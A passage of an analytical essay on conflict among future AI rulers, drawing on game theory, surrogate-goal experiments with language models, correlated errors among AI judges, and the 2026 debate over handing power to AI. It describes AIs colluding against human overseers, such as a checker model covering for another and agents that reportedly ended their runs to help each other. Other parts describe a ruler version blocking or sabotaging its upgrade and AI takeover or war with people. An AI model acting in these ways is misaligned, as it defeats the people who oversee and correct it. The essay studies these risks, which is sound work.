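| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option B would never choose on its own, conceding everything, which gives A 8 and B 0. If A dares and B swerves in the new game, B concedes and A transfers 3 to B, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both dare, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they actually collide and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average instead of −9.

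Sauerberg and Oesterheld make a collision less harmful without making the two sides bolder. Each new payoff is half the old one, plus 2.5, so the rewards of daring shrink along with its dangers. In both the old and new games, a ruler should dare only if it thinks the chance of the other daring is below one in six. Rulers therefore have no reason to play differently, and they don't need to agree about who would have won.

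The rulers still have to agree on which improvement to adopt, since some improvements favour A and others favour B. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements available more often but also tended to make choosing between them harder. This dispute is still better to have than the original one, because if the rulers fail to settle it, they only return to the game they were already playing.

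*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that read each other and have a similar fallback. If their usual demands would clash, the programs switch to an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash. Two rulers that each insisted on 55% of a territory might then end up with a poor settlement instead of a war.

A surrogate goal is a related protection against threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob makes the AI agent that negotiates for him care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent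 refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

An AI ruler might learn to treat a threat against an empty building as seriously as a threat against a city. This surrogate goal would make threats less harmful when carried out, but it would not prevent extortion, because the ruler would still lose territory whenever it gave in. Rivals would also have to believe that the ruler really cared about the building, or they would keep threatening the city.

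Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 invented scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. A successful model gives in to both threats equally often.

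Instructing the models worked poorly. Retraining worked much better, as did a three-step procedure that detected a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one and had the model answer only the rewritten version. The three-step procedure also caused the fewest side effects, such as the model trying to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. The retrained model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so newer models might well do better. But the experiments tested how a model responds to threats, not whether a hostile superintelligence would believe that the model really had a surrogate goal.

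### Stronger promises and stronger threats

A ruler that can bind itself to keep a treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose A demands 20 units of resources from B and threatens damage that would leave B worse off by 30 units and A by 10. B can ignore the threat if A can't bind itself, because A would gain nothing by carrying it out. But if A can bind itself, B does better to give up 20 units than to lose 30.

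But B may already have bound itself never to give in. If A thinks there is a 20% chance of this, it expects to gain 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 from making the threat, so it does. One time in five, both sides suffer damage they would have avoided if A's threats had been empty. A could prevent this by reading B's commitments first, so the danger is greatest if rulers can make binding commitments before they can read each other's.

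Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could make conflict worse by encouraging more threats, even if perfect credibility would solve the problems of secrecy and broken promises. AI rulers may also be able to start a war before they can verify a treaty, so the early years of AI rule could be more dangerous than either past human rule or a later period of reliable treaties.

### Who gains from these deals?

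The same methods could help AIs cooperate against people. Developers often use one AI to check another's work, which fails if the checker covers for the other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma as possible collusion, and suggest that developers may need to limit what AIs can learn about one another. Transparency between AI rulers could therefore be dangerous even if it helps keep them at peace, because the knowledge that lets them trust each other's treaties could also help them plot against people.

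Their simulations use simple programs, but there is at least one real case of AIs making sacrifices for each other. Duclaux and colleagues note that during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. It isn't clear why, and the agents had no formal agreement. The case therefore shows that AIs can collude, but not that they would need any of these methods to do it.

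Both AI Futures scenarios end with AIs making a bargain at people's expense. In AI 2027, the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs combines those AIs' own goals, but they present it as serving both countries and the rest of humanity. The governments install it under international monitoring.

People do better in the 2026 scenario because they have a loyal negotiator, Elara-3, and its two rivals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have little interest in Earth. But the rivals get three quarters of outer space despite having only a 10% chance of winning a fight. If the two sides split the gains from peace equally, the formula for A's share gives this result only if Elara-3's side thought the harm from war would be worse than losing all of outer space. This is roughly the scenario's explanation, since Elara-3 wants to avoid mass deaths and dislikes risk, while its rivals are willing to gamble. An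 AI could therefore get worse terms because it cares about people.

Even this relatively happy bargain is burdensome to enforce. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, station inspectors in the remaining datacentres and conduct mass surveillance for hidden weapons. It takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the treaty's enforcer. The scenario's author acknowledges borrowing the idea of a joint successor from AI 2027 after other endings ran into problems, so the resemblance between the two stories is not independent evidence that real AIs would choose this solution.

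The governments that relied on Agent-4 and Deep-2 learn only about the arms-control treaty, and the authoritarian ones later fall to a world government led by the United States. The governments could not have checked the successor's goals themselves, because they were much less intelligent than the AIs that designed it. People in that position would need a loyal AI to check the treaty, and would have to establish its loyalty while they could still replace it.

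## Would a single AI ruler end the danger?

In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, because each has reason to fear the others and strike first. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to stop everyone else from fighting. States have no sovereign above them, and several AI rulers wouldn't have one either. A singleton, which has no rival able to challenge it, would be such a sovereign.

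Bostrom adds that a singleton could solve problems that rivals cannot solve separately. It would not need an arms race, which is wasteful even if it never leads to war, and it could prevent a scramble for outer space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. Secrets, shifts in power and clashing demands can push rational rulers into war, but they could not cause a war between rulers if there were only one.

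But human sovereigns have not ended war within their own borders. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of its conflict database, states took part in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, only eight of them between states. A follower of Hobbes could answer that many of the governments involved were too weak to count as sovereigns. A singleton, by definition, could not lose a civil war, but it might still fight one or kill people who could not fight back.

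Creating a singleton might also take a war. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first sufficiently powerful AI would have reason to attack potential rivals before they could defend themselves. In their model, the attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the rival needs to catch up in development and then prepare a defence. If the rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare will succeed. If the rival is only 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival will be ready in time, and there will be at least two rulers.

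### War with the ruled

A single AI ruler would still have subjects. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining theory of war to examine whether AIs and people would fight each other. The AIs he considers have goals that conflict with ours, can plan around our decisions, and have about as much power as we do. They could fight a civil war without having a state of their own. Goldstein imagines them starting by going on strike against the companies that employ them, then pooling money, then paying for their own police, until they could resist an attack from a small country.

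The two sides might disagree about who would win. An AI's test scores don't translate into odds of victory, nobody has ever fought such a war, and biological weapons could devastate humans but would not affect an AI. Goldstein admits that both sides might be equally unsure, which would not by itself make them disagree. But he expects many people to be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools.

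Suppose a war would destroy 20 units out of 100 and the winner would keep the other 80. People certain of winning would expect 80 from fighting, and AIs that put their own chance at 50% would expect 40. No division of the 100 units could give both sides at least as much as they expect from war, and the same is true whenever the AIs think they have more than a one in four chance of winning.

Power could also shift too fast for a settlement to last. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. Goldstein points out that humans and AIs would probably disagree about power itself, including whether AIs should be allowed to improve themselves and whether people should keep an off-switch. Compromise is difficult because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the AIs stronger the next time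 the two sides bargained.

If a war did start, it might be unusually hard to limit. Human enemies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points, because each side can expect the other to recognise them without negotiation. In Goldstein's example, scaled to a prize of 100, each side gets 40 if both limit the war and 10 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 30. Each side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

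Focal points give enemies a reason to expect restraint, but most focal points depend on the two sides being alike. AIs may have no civilians for us to spare in return for sparing ours. They may have no cities, and their datacentres may be inside ours. Even a simple policy of treating AIs as they treat us is hard to follow if nothing we can do to them resembles what they did to us.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these problems. People could measure AI capabilities better, run war games, and build AIs that analyse evidence much as we do. They could limit the growth of AI capabilities and prevent AIs from improving themselves. To create new focal points, they could publish "price lists", an idea the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955, with each human city matched to a computing cluster. Or they could give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its borders.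 Trade and property rights would give both sides more to lose. AIs could also become citizens of democracies, or form a democracy of their own, since democracies almost never fight one another.

Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AIs to organise, by building them to different designs and encouraging them to identify with existing countries, but a state in Antarctica would give them somewhere to organise. Giving AIs the vote raises another problem, because an AI that could copy itself could create any number of voters.

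All of this assumes that each side can seriously hurt the other. Goldstein sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than people, because the stronger side loses less from fighting as the gap widens. He compares them to humans stepping on ant-hills, which can be explained without a theory of bargaining. His account therefore covers the period before a takeover much better than the period after it.

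After a completed takeover, the ruler would have little reason to bargain over an off-switch or worry about retaliation. A price list would be useless if people could no longer destroy anything on it. Their property rights would last only as long as the ruler chose to respect them. People would keep some bargaining power while the ruler needed them to run its power stations and chip factories, but beyond that, their safety would depend on its goals.

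Even if war with people then became rare, people might still not be safe. Uppsala University counts one-sided violence, such as massacres of civilians, separately from battles. It recorded about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, the most since 1994, largely because of massacres after a paramilitary group captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. If an AI ruler wanted to kill people who couldn't resist, the result would look more like these massacres than like a war.

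### A ruler divided against itself

Bostrom says a singleton could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Even a ruler made of copies of one model might not stay united, because copies that do different work learn different things. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many, suggests that AIs learning continually from one another could drift away from human values even if their opinions changed at random, because most random changes would take them further away.

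Suppose an AI ruler had 400,000 copies, like the AI in AI 2027, and each copy had a one in a million chance per day of developing a goal that conflicted with the ruler's. After a year, about 146 copies would have developed such a goal. The ruler could compare copies with a stored original and reset any whose goals had changed in this way, but it would have to distinguish harmful changes from useful learning.

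Replacing the whole system raises a similar problem. If the current version of a ruler wants to preserve forests and the next version prefers farmland, the current version has reason to block or sabotage the upgrade. The new version could promise to leave the forests alone, but nobody could enforce that promise once it was in charge. A singleton has an advantage over competing rulers here because it can postpone an upgrade without falling behind anyone, but postponing also leaves any faults in the old version in place.

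Part of a ruler might also want a conflict that would be bad for the whole. Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* models leaders who receive a larger share of a war's gains than of its costs. Suppose two divisions of an AI ruler each control 100 units of computing power. A fight between them would destroy 10 units on each side, and the winner would take another 20 from the loser. If the odds are even, each division would on average gain 10 units and lose 20, so neither should want to fight.

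But suppose the AI in charge of each division has a share in the gains three times as large as its share in the losses. Each then weighs a gain of 30 against a loss of 20, so both prefer to fight. They would fight even if they agreed about the odds and could sign a binding treaty, because neither would pay the other for peace. If only one of them had this bias, the other could pay it 4 units to keep the peace.

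A competent singleton would presumably forbid its divisions to fight over computers, but it might have more trouble with a division that gained from conflict with people. If its security division received more computing power whenever there was unrest, that division would have reason to exaggerate or provoke threats, while other divisions and the human population suffered the losses. A ruler that designed its own divisions could correct such incentives more easily than a human government can. However, Jackson and Morelli show that an aggressive leader, like a spiteful one, can win better terms from other countries, so an AI ruler might build an aggressive negotiator on purpose.

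### Copies that make the same mistake

A ruler can reduce the risk of splits by keeping its parts identical, but identical parts are bad at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose five judges each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three err at once, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Five copies that always reason the same way err together, so their majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

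Real copies might fall somewhere in between. A language model's answers are partly random, so asking several copies can remove random errors but not errors they all share. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *r*, their vote is about as reliable a sample as one from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and so are 400,000. If each copy is more likely than not to get a certain 2% of decisions wrong, their vote will get about 2% of decisions wrong, however many copies there are.

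Today's models share many errors even when different companies made them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By a similar formula, the nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

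Greater ability doesn't seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. For two closely related models from Meta, which are a better guide to how copies would behave, the figure was 97%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved, and warned that people may rely more on AI oversight just as this happens.

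Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But this more independent group was right 91.5% of the time, while the majority of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time.

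A majority can also overrule the one member who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If one copy of an AI ruler foresaw a disaster and the others didn't, a vote among them might do more harm than good.

These tests are very different from governing, and a superintelligent ruler would make far fewer errors on them. They also don't measure how many of its remaining errors its copies would share. But since rival companies' products overlap in their errors, there is little reason to expect copies of a single system to be good checks on each other. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regions within its territory. That would help with shared errors, but greater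 differences between the parts would also give them more to disagree about.

### Ruin without an enemy

If a country adopts a ruinous economic policy today, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can see that other countries are doing better. Bostrom points out that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", so a bad one would face none of these corrections.

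Suppose a ruler replaces every staple crop in its territory with a new variety that has a 5% chance of failing. If a single AI ruler does this worldwide, there is a 5% chance of a global famine with nobody left to send food. If ten rulers of equal territories each choose a different variety, and the risks are independent, the same number of people go hungry on average, but the chance that every harvest fails is about one in ten trillion. This advantage mostly disappears if the ten rulers think so much alike that they all choose the same variety.

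A single ruler is safer than several if one mistake could harm the whole world. For example, if each ruler has a 1% chance of recklessly running an experiment that would release a virus capable of killing everyone, the chance of a release is 1% with one ruler and 9.6% with ten independent rulers. Careful rulers can prevent this only if they can find out about the experiment and stop it.

### One ruler or several?

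Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several AIs in power than with one. They imagine that each new advanced AI has a one in ten chance of having goals compatible with ours. A single ruling AI would then have a 10% chance of being friendly. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be friendly, and these could advocate for us. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

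With only a few rulers, we could not count on having an advocate. The chance that at least one of five is friendly is 41%, and it takes 20 rulers to raise this to 88%. These figures also assume that each AI's goals are independent of the others', which is doubtful for the same reason that independent errors are. If every developer used the same flawed training method, the AIs might all be friendly or all be hostile, and having more of them would not help. Even a friendly minority would need enough power to make the others listen.

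*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that several AIs would also be preferable because people could learn from early failures. With a singleton, developers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. If no AI could dominate, a badly designed one might do limited damage, and others could contain it much as societies contain criminals. Containment would require defence to be at least about as easy as attack, and most of the AIs to stay friendly. The essay acknowledges that competition may favour selfish AIs, as Hinton also argues.

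Rivalry might also restrain the rulers. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* notes that nuclear weapons have been used only while a single state had them. It argues that parity between the United States and the Soviet Union then prevented their use and eventually made treaties possible. The article is about parity between the United States and China, and its argument applies less well to AI rulers. Nuclear deterrence threatens cities, so it would restrain an AI ruler only if the ruler cared about the people in them or kept something it valued there.

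The main danger of several AI rulers is that people could die in their wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of lasting conflict between AIs, even if many of them were friendly. They accept that if such conflict were likely enough, people might do better to gamble once on the goals of a single ruler.

Whether a single ruler would be safer than several depends on how likely the several are to fight a ruinous war. Suppose, generously, that such a war is the only danger people would face under several rulers. If the chance of war were 2% per year, people would have a 13% chance of surviving a century, and after 114 years their chance would fall below the 10% they would have had under a single ruler. If the chance of war were only 0.1% per year, they would have a 90% chance of surviving a century, and several rulers would be much the better choice.

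The comparison also depends on how good developers become at giving AIs the right goals. If a single ruler had a 90% chance of being friendly, several rulers with a 2% annual risk of war would become the more dangerous choice within six years. The case for several rulers is therefore strongest if developers often fail to make AIs friendly but the AIs are still very good at keeping the peace with one another.

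## Would AI rulers carry on human disputes?

Two countries that claim the same island will still both claim it after AIs take over their governments. If each country has its own AI, each AI will take over its country's claim, along with weapons it could use to enforce it. If one AI governs both countries, it will have to decide who gets the island, and the losing side may question the AI's right to decide. Either could happen even if the AIs have no ambitions of their own, because the dispute comes from people.

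### How a loyal AI could start an unwanted war

An AI's principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that an AI could be faithful to its principal and still enter a war that the principal would have rejected after thinking it over. For this to happen, the AI must be bad at some part of bargaining or misunderstand what its principal wants, and asking the principal must fail to prevent the war.

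Suppose state A's AI is bargaining over a territory worth 100 and correctly puts A's chance of winning a war at 60%. It believes its government would count the war's destruction as a loss of 5, so it values the war at 55 and turns down an offer of 45. But the government cares more about its soldiers than the AI realised, and would have counted the destruction as a loss of 30. The war was therefore worth only 30 to the government, less than the offer, so a loyal AI that was right about the odds still started a war its government did not want.

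Requiring the AI to ask before it does anything irreversible may not prevent catastrophic decisions. A government may not know how many lives it would give up for a province. It may also have unstated views about how to bargain, such as wanting its AI to reconsider what counts as a fair division before committing to a demand. Leaders might even approve a rigid threat in advance because the AI sincerely advises it. If war followed, they might leave the AI in charge because they thought it would fight better than they could.

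An AI that could run a war should also be able to forecast one, and a loyal AI would warn its leaders if they were about to get everyone killed. They would have every reason to listen, and human leaders with nuclear weapons have so far avoided destroying one another. This objection is good if the AI is excellent at everything, but weaker if it is brilliant at designing weapons and mediocre at diplomacy, since leaders who had seen it succeed at weapons design might trust it too much with diplomacy.

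Loyal AIs could do much of the research on avoiding such wars. Clifton and his co-authors still want people to do some of it beforehand, including writing a manual for those who oversee these systems, because an early AI could make a bad commitment before anyone had worked out how to prevent it.

### Cheaper wars

Loyal AI could also make war more attractive to the people who start it. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about AI under a state's full control, argues that it could lower the cost of war and make agreements harder to enforce. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and leaders may believe that a war that begins in computer networks will stay there. A state could not rely on a non-aggression pact if it could not tell whether the other side's AI was already hidden in its own radar.

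The less destructive a war would be, the narrower the range of settlements both sides would prefer to fighting, so a smaller mistake is enough to start one. If losses really were low, the war might not be a catastrophe, since machines would do most of the fighting and account for most of the losses. It is more dangerous for leaders to expect low losses and start a war that turns out to be much more destructive.

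Leaders who go to war also risk losing political support. Alexander points out that a president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers to obey and workers to keep the economy running, and that AI could replace both. He is writing about coups, but the same seems true of unpopular wars. A leader with an army of machines would not have to persuade conscripts to fight or answer to their parents.

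The essay nevertheless concludes that loyal AI would not make conflict much more likely. If one state got far ahead, the others would be too weak to fight it. If several states stayed level, each might hesitate to use its best AI for fear that the enemy would capture it. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair their own weak points. The states might instead wage a long campaign of sabotage, with each attack too small to detect.

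These are reasonable guesses, but people have guessed wrong about such things before. The essay notes that defence had the advantage in the First World War, though most had assumed attack would. It also passes on Yudkowsky's warning that a state losing an arms race might loosen the constraints on its AI to get better performance. The state might then no longer have a loyal AI.

### Could AI find settlements that people miss?

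Some quarrels last because neither side notices a good trade. Suppose two provinces dispute a river and a port. One values the river at 10 and the port at 2, and the other values them the reverse. If they split both evenly, each gets 6, but if each takes the one it prefers, each gets 10. Somebody has to learn what each side cares about less to find this deal, and angry people are reluctant to reveal that.

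Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested significantly more trade-offs. The evidence that it helped people reach better deals was marginal. A professional mediator might have done as well as the AI.

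In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI that helps groups find common ground. Group members write their opinions, the machine drafts a joint statement, and it revises the draft after they criticise it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine outperformed human mediators and left groups less divided than before. Its first drafts weighted majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but its revised drafts gave minorities more weight. The two sides might disagree about whether this favours the minority unfairly.

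These results are encouraging about discussion, but the participants gave up nothing by approving a statement. People can also get along better without agreeing more. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model suggested more polite and understanding wordings for political messages. The recipients rated the conversations more highly, but participants' policy views did not systematically change.

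Small models from 2025 were bad at negotiating for one side, which is a different job from mediating. In a simulated sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human pairs settled at about $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range. Two of the models tended towards $225,000, the least the seller would accept, whichever side they were on. Models acting as sellers often revealed their minimum price, despite instructions not to. Newer models would probably do better, but states would need to be sure of that before letting an AI negotiate over a border.

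*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people seemed to trade by unwritten rules of fairness. Programs that calculated the most profitable offers gained more, but the other parties often refused those offers. The paper recommends checking whether an AI negotiator shares its principal's intentions, attitude to risk and sense of what is acceptable, as well as counting its deals. State A's AI would have failed that check because it misjudged how much its government cared about soldiers.

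Even a very good proposal does not end a dispute unless both sides accept it. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs loyal to different people will inherit their conflicting wishes, and that no AI can settle the conflict because the people on the other side have not agreed to respect its decision. It also claims that only democratic procedures can win that agreement. That claim is too strong, since companies and even states sometimes accept an arbitrator's ruling. But they usually agree on the arbitrator first, and rival states might each insist on their own AI.

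### The handover debate of 2026

People could avoid that problem by giving power to AIs meant to serve everyone. Alexander distinguishes this from the view that AIs should replace people, which he considers very bad. He thinks of the state as a service that provides order, coordination and help for the poor. He thinks we should let machines collect rubbish if they can do it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat the presidency differently.

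In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an old company slide described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that since ancient Greece, defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions than democracy can make. He doubted they were right, but said that even if they were, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or security. He was more open to AI doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

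Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that other leaders at Anthropic have supported handover to AI much more openly than Amodei. The essay cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports the idea, and says the general public strongly opposes it.

Amodei's objection is strongest against a handover that a company imposes. If voters chose an AI ruler, they would be exercising self-determination, at least on the day of the vote. Voters can remove a human president at the next election, but a superintelligence that controlled the army might leave only if it chose to. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies the same objection to Amodei himself, because nobody voted to build such systems. Amodei has suggested that elected governments might share in overseeing the technology, but those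 governments would bring their own disagreements.

### An army loyal to democracy

The mildest of Alexander's proposals is meant to stop coups. If military AIs obeyed the president, the president could seize power at any time. Requiring approval from the speaker of the House and the military chiefs as well would still let these few people seize power together. Even a 1% chance of a successful coup each year would mean a 63% chance of at least one over a century. Alexander therefore suggests military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to take part in a coup.

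Such an army would settle who can use force to take power and leave almost everything else to elections. But people would still disagree about what democracy requires. If a president postponed an election because of an epidemic, both parties might claim to be defending the constitution, and the AIs would have to choose between them. Alexander calls the proposal "Kemalist AI", which recalls the Turkish army, whose officers saw themselves as guardians of Atatürk's republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

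A struggle over the AIs' values would therefore focus on a few unusual but decisive cases. The losers of an ordinary election would have good reason to accept the result, because the same army would protect their right to win the next one.

### An AI president

In Alexander's thought experiment, an honest, selfless AI runs for president. It could end corruption and disputes that persist because politicians lie. Alexander fears that without such an AI, elections could become contests in AI-written propaganda, and fifty more years of political decline could lead to dictatorship or civil war.

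However, many disputes would continue even under an honest AI president. Alexander asks readers to imagine that the AI's policies are closer to their own than any rival's are, but that cannot be true for everyone. If 55% of voters want abortion to be legal and 45% want it banned, even a perfectly wise president has to disappoint one side. The AI might find a compromise that people had missed, but there may not be one.

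Parties would then have reason to fight over how developers trained the candidate. A party that got its view of abortion into the training might win more than it could by campaigning, and voters would find it harder to see what had happened. The losers might still accept the AI as they accept presidents they voted against, but only if they could hope to replace it.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) rejects any ruler they could not replace. Zhou argues that people, and even the different wishes within one person, are always in conflict, and that no diplomacy can let all of them win. A permanent peace would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou answers supporters of handover with "I do not consent".

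A party has more reason to rebel if it expects to be out of power permanently. Suppose being in power is worth 100 to a party and being out of power is worth nothing. A rebellion would succeed 25% of the time and cause the party losses of 10, so its expected value is 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 15. A party that expects to win 40% of future elections does better by waiting, which is worth 40 on average. But if an AI will rule against it forever, waiting is worth nothing and rebellion looks better.

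The party would give up on rebellion only if its chance of success fell below 10%, as it surely would against a superintelligence. The ruler could therefore keep the peace even if the losers never accepted its decisions. Zhou's objection would still apply, because it is about consent rather than violence.

### A representative for every citizen

Alexander's legislature of personal AIs is partly a response to California's ballot measures, where interest groups can hide benefits for themselves in a law with an attractive name. Few voters have time to read the details, but their AIs would. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, identifies the same bottleneck. AI mediators can already combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion changes.

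Millions of tireless negotiators could find many trades like the one over the river and the port, but they would find fewer where both sides cared most about the same thing. A small minority with nothing to offer might lose every vote, and better negotiators on the majority's side would not help it.

People would also fight over which values each AI representative should attribute to its citizen. The representative is supposed to vote as the citizen would if they were smarter and better informed, so someone has to decide what that version of the citizen would think. A devout voter's AI might predict that they would lose their faith after enough reading, and begin to vote accordingly. The voter could overrule it on a particular issue only if they noticed what it was doing.

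Small errors could change the result of a close vote if one company trained all the representatives. A bias that moved 2% of the votes from one side to the other would turn a 51–49 victory into a 49–51 defeat. The losers would have less reason to accept a narrow result than they do now, unless they could check how the other side's AIs had reached their decisions.

### Letting an AI work out what is right

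A bolder proposal would leave the ruler's values partly open. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for AIs that study moral questions and change their minds when they find good arguments. These AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise seek a compromise that weights each moral theory by the share of people who would accept it after careful thought. For example, a theory that 30% of people would accept would get 30% of the seats in an imaginary parliament.

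Bentham's Bulldog suggests that rival groups might agree to let an AI settle their disputes because each expects it to take their side. Suppose two religious movements are each 80% sure that a wise AI would side with them, and winning the dispute is worth 100 to each. Each then expects 80 from letting the AI decide, compared with 50 from splitting the difference. Overconfidence, which makes people willing to fight, would in this case make both movements willing to accept the AI's decision.

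But at least one movement would be disappointed and, like the loser of a lottery in Powell's argument, might then prefer to fight. A movement might also decide that the AI had reasoned badly, especially if its arguments were too hard for people to follow. The movements would then be fighting over who had the right to judge whether the AI was good at moral philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes another bargain, in which people keep the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. This could settle a dispute between people who care about distant galaxies and people who mostly don't. It would do little to end existing wars, because people have only fought over places on Earth, which the bargain leaves to people.

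The essay suggests requiring AIs from several companies to agree before acting, to stop a company or government from building its own interests into the ruler. If each of three AIs independently had a 10% chance of secretly serving its maker, there would be only a 0.1% chance that all three did, but a 27% chance that at least one did. That one could refuse to agree until its maker got something in return. The AIs might also share a bias, since models from different companies already share many errors.

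A larger dispute would be over who should have political rights. Bentham's Bulldog would extend them to digital minds, meaning AIs that may have experiences of their own, and expects that these minds would eventually be numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. On this view, excluding them would deny far more beings a say than handover would. Many people would see the same reform as losing their country. The essay proposes a legal process for taking power back if handover comes early, but it would work only if the AIs in power continued to respect it.

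### Keeping people in control

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay arguing that people must remain in control of the future. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, because we might be unable to control something vastly beyond our understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

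The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a similar appeal to governments the same day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, built on four commitments. AI should do what we want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

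This would leave decisions with governments that people can argue with and, in democracies, remove. It would not settle any existing human dispute, and it isn't meant to. People disagree a great deal about "what we want." India and Pakistan could both keep perfect control of their AIs and still want different things for Kashmir. Human control would also not stop a president with an obedient army of machines from becoming a dictator. That danger led Alexander to propose an army loyal to democracy.

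In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) also opposes handover, but thinks opposing it is not enough: "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He thinks strong forces would push people towards it, and that once superintelligence existed, every known alternative would look even worse in some way. Elsewhere, he has described the alternatives as either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

Competition is one reason to expect instability. Suppose several countries insist on human approval for important decisions and their economies grow by 10% a year, while another lets AI decide and grows by 20%. After ten years, its economy relative to each of theirs would be about 2.4 times what it was at the start. The others would then have to let AI decide too, stop that country or accept its dominance. Mowshowitz concludes that nobody should keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan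 for what happens afterwards.

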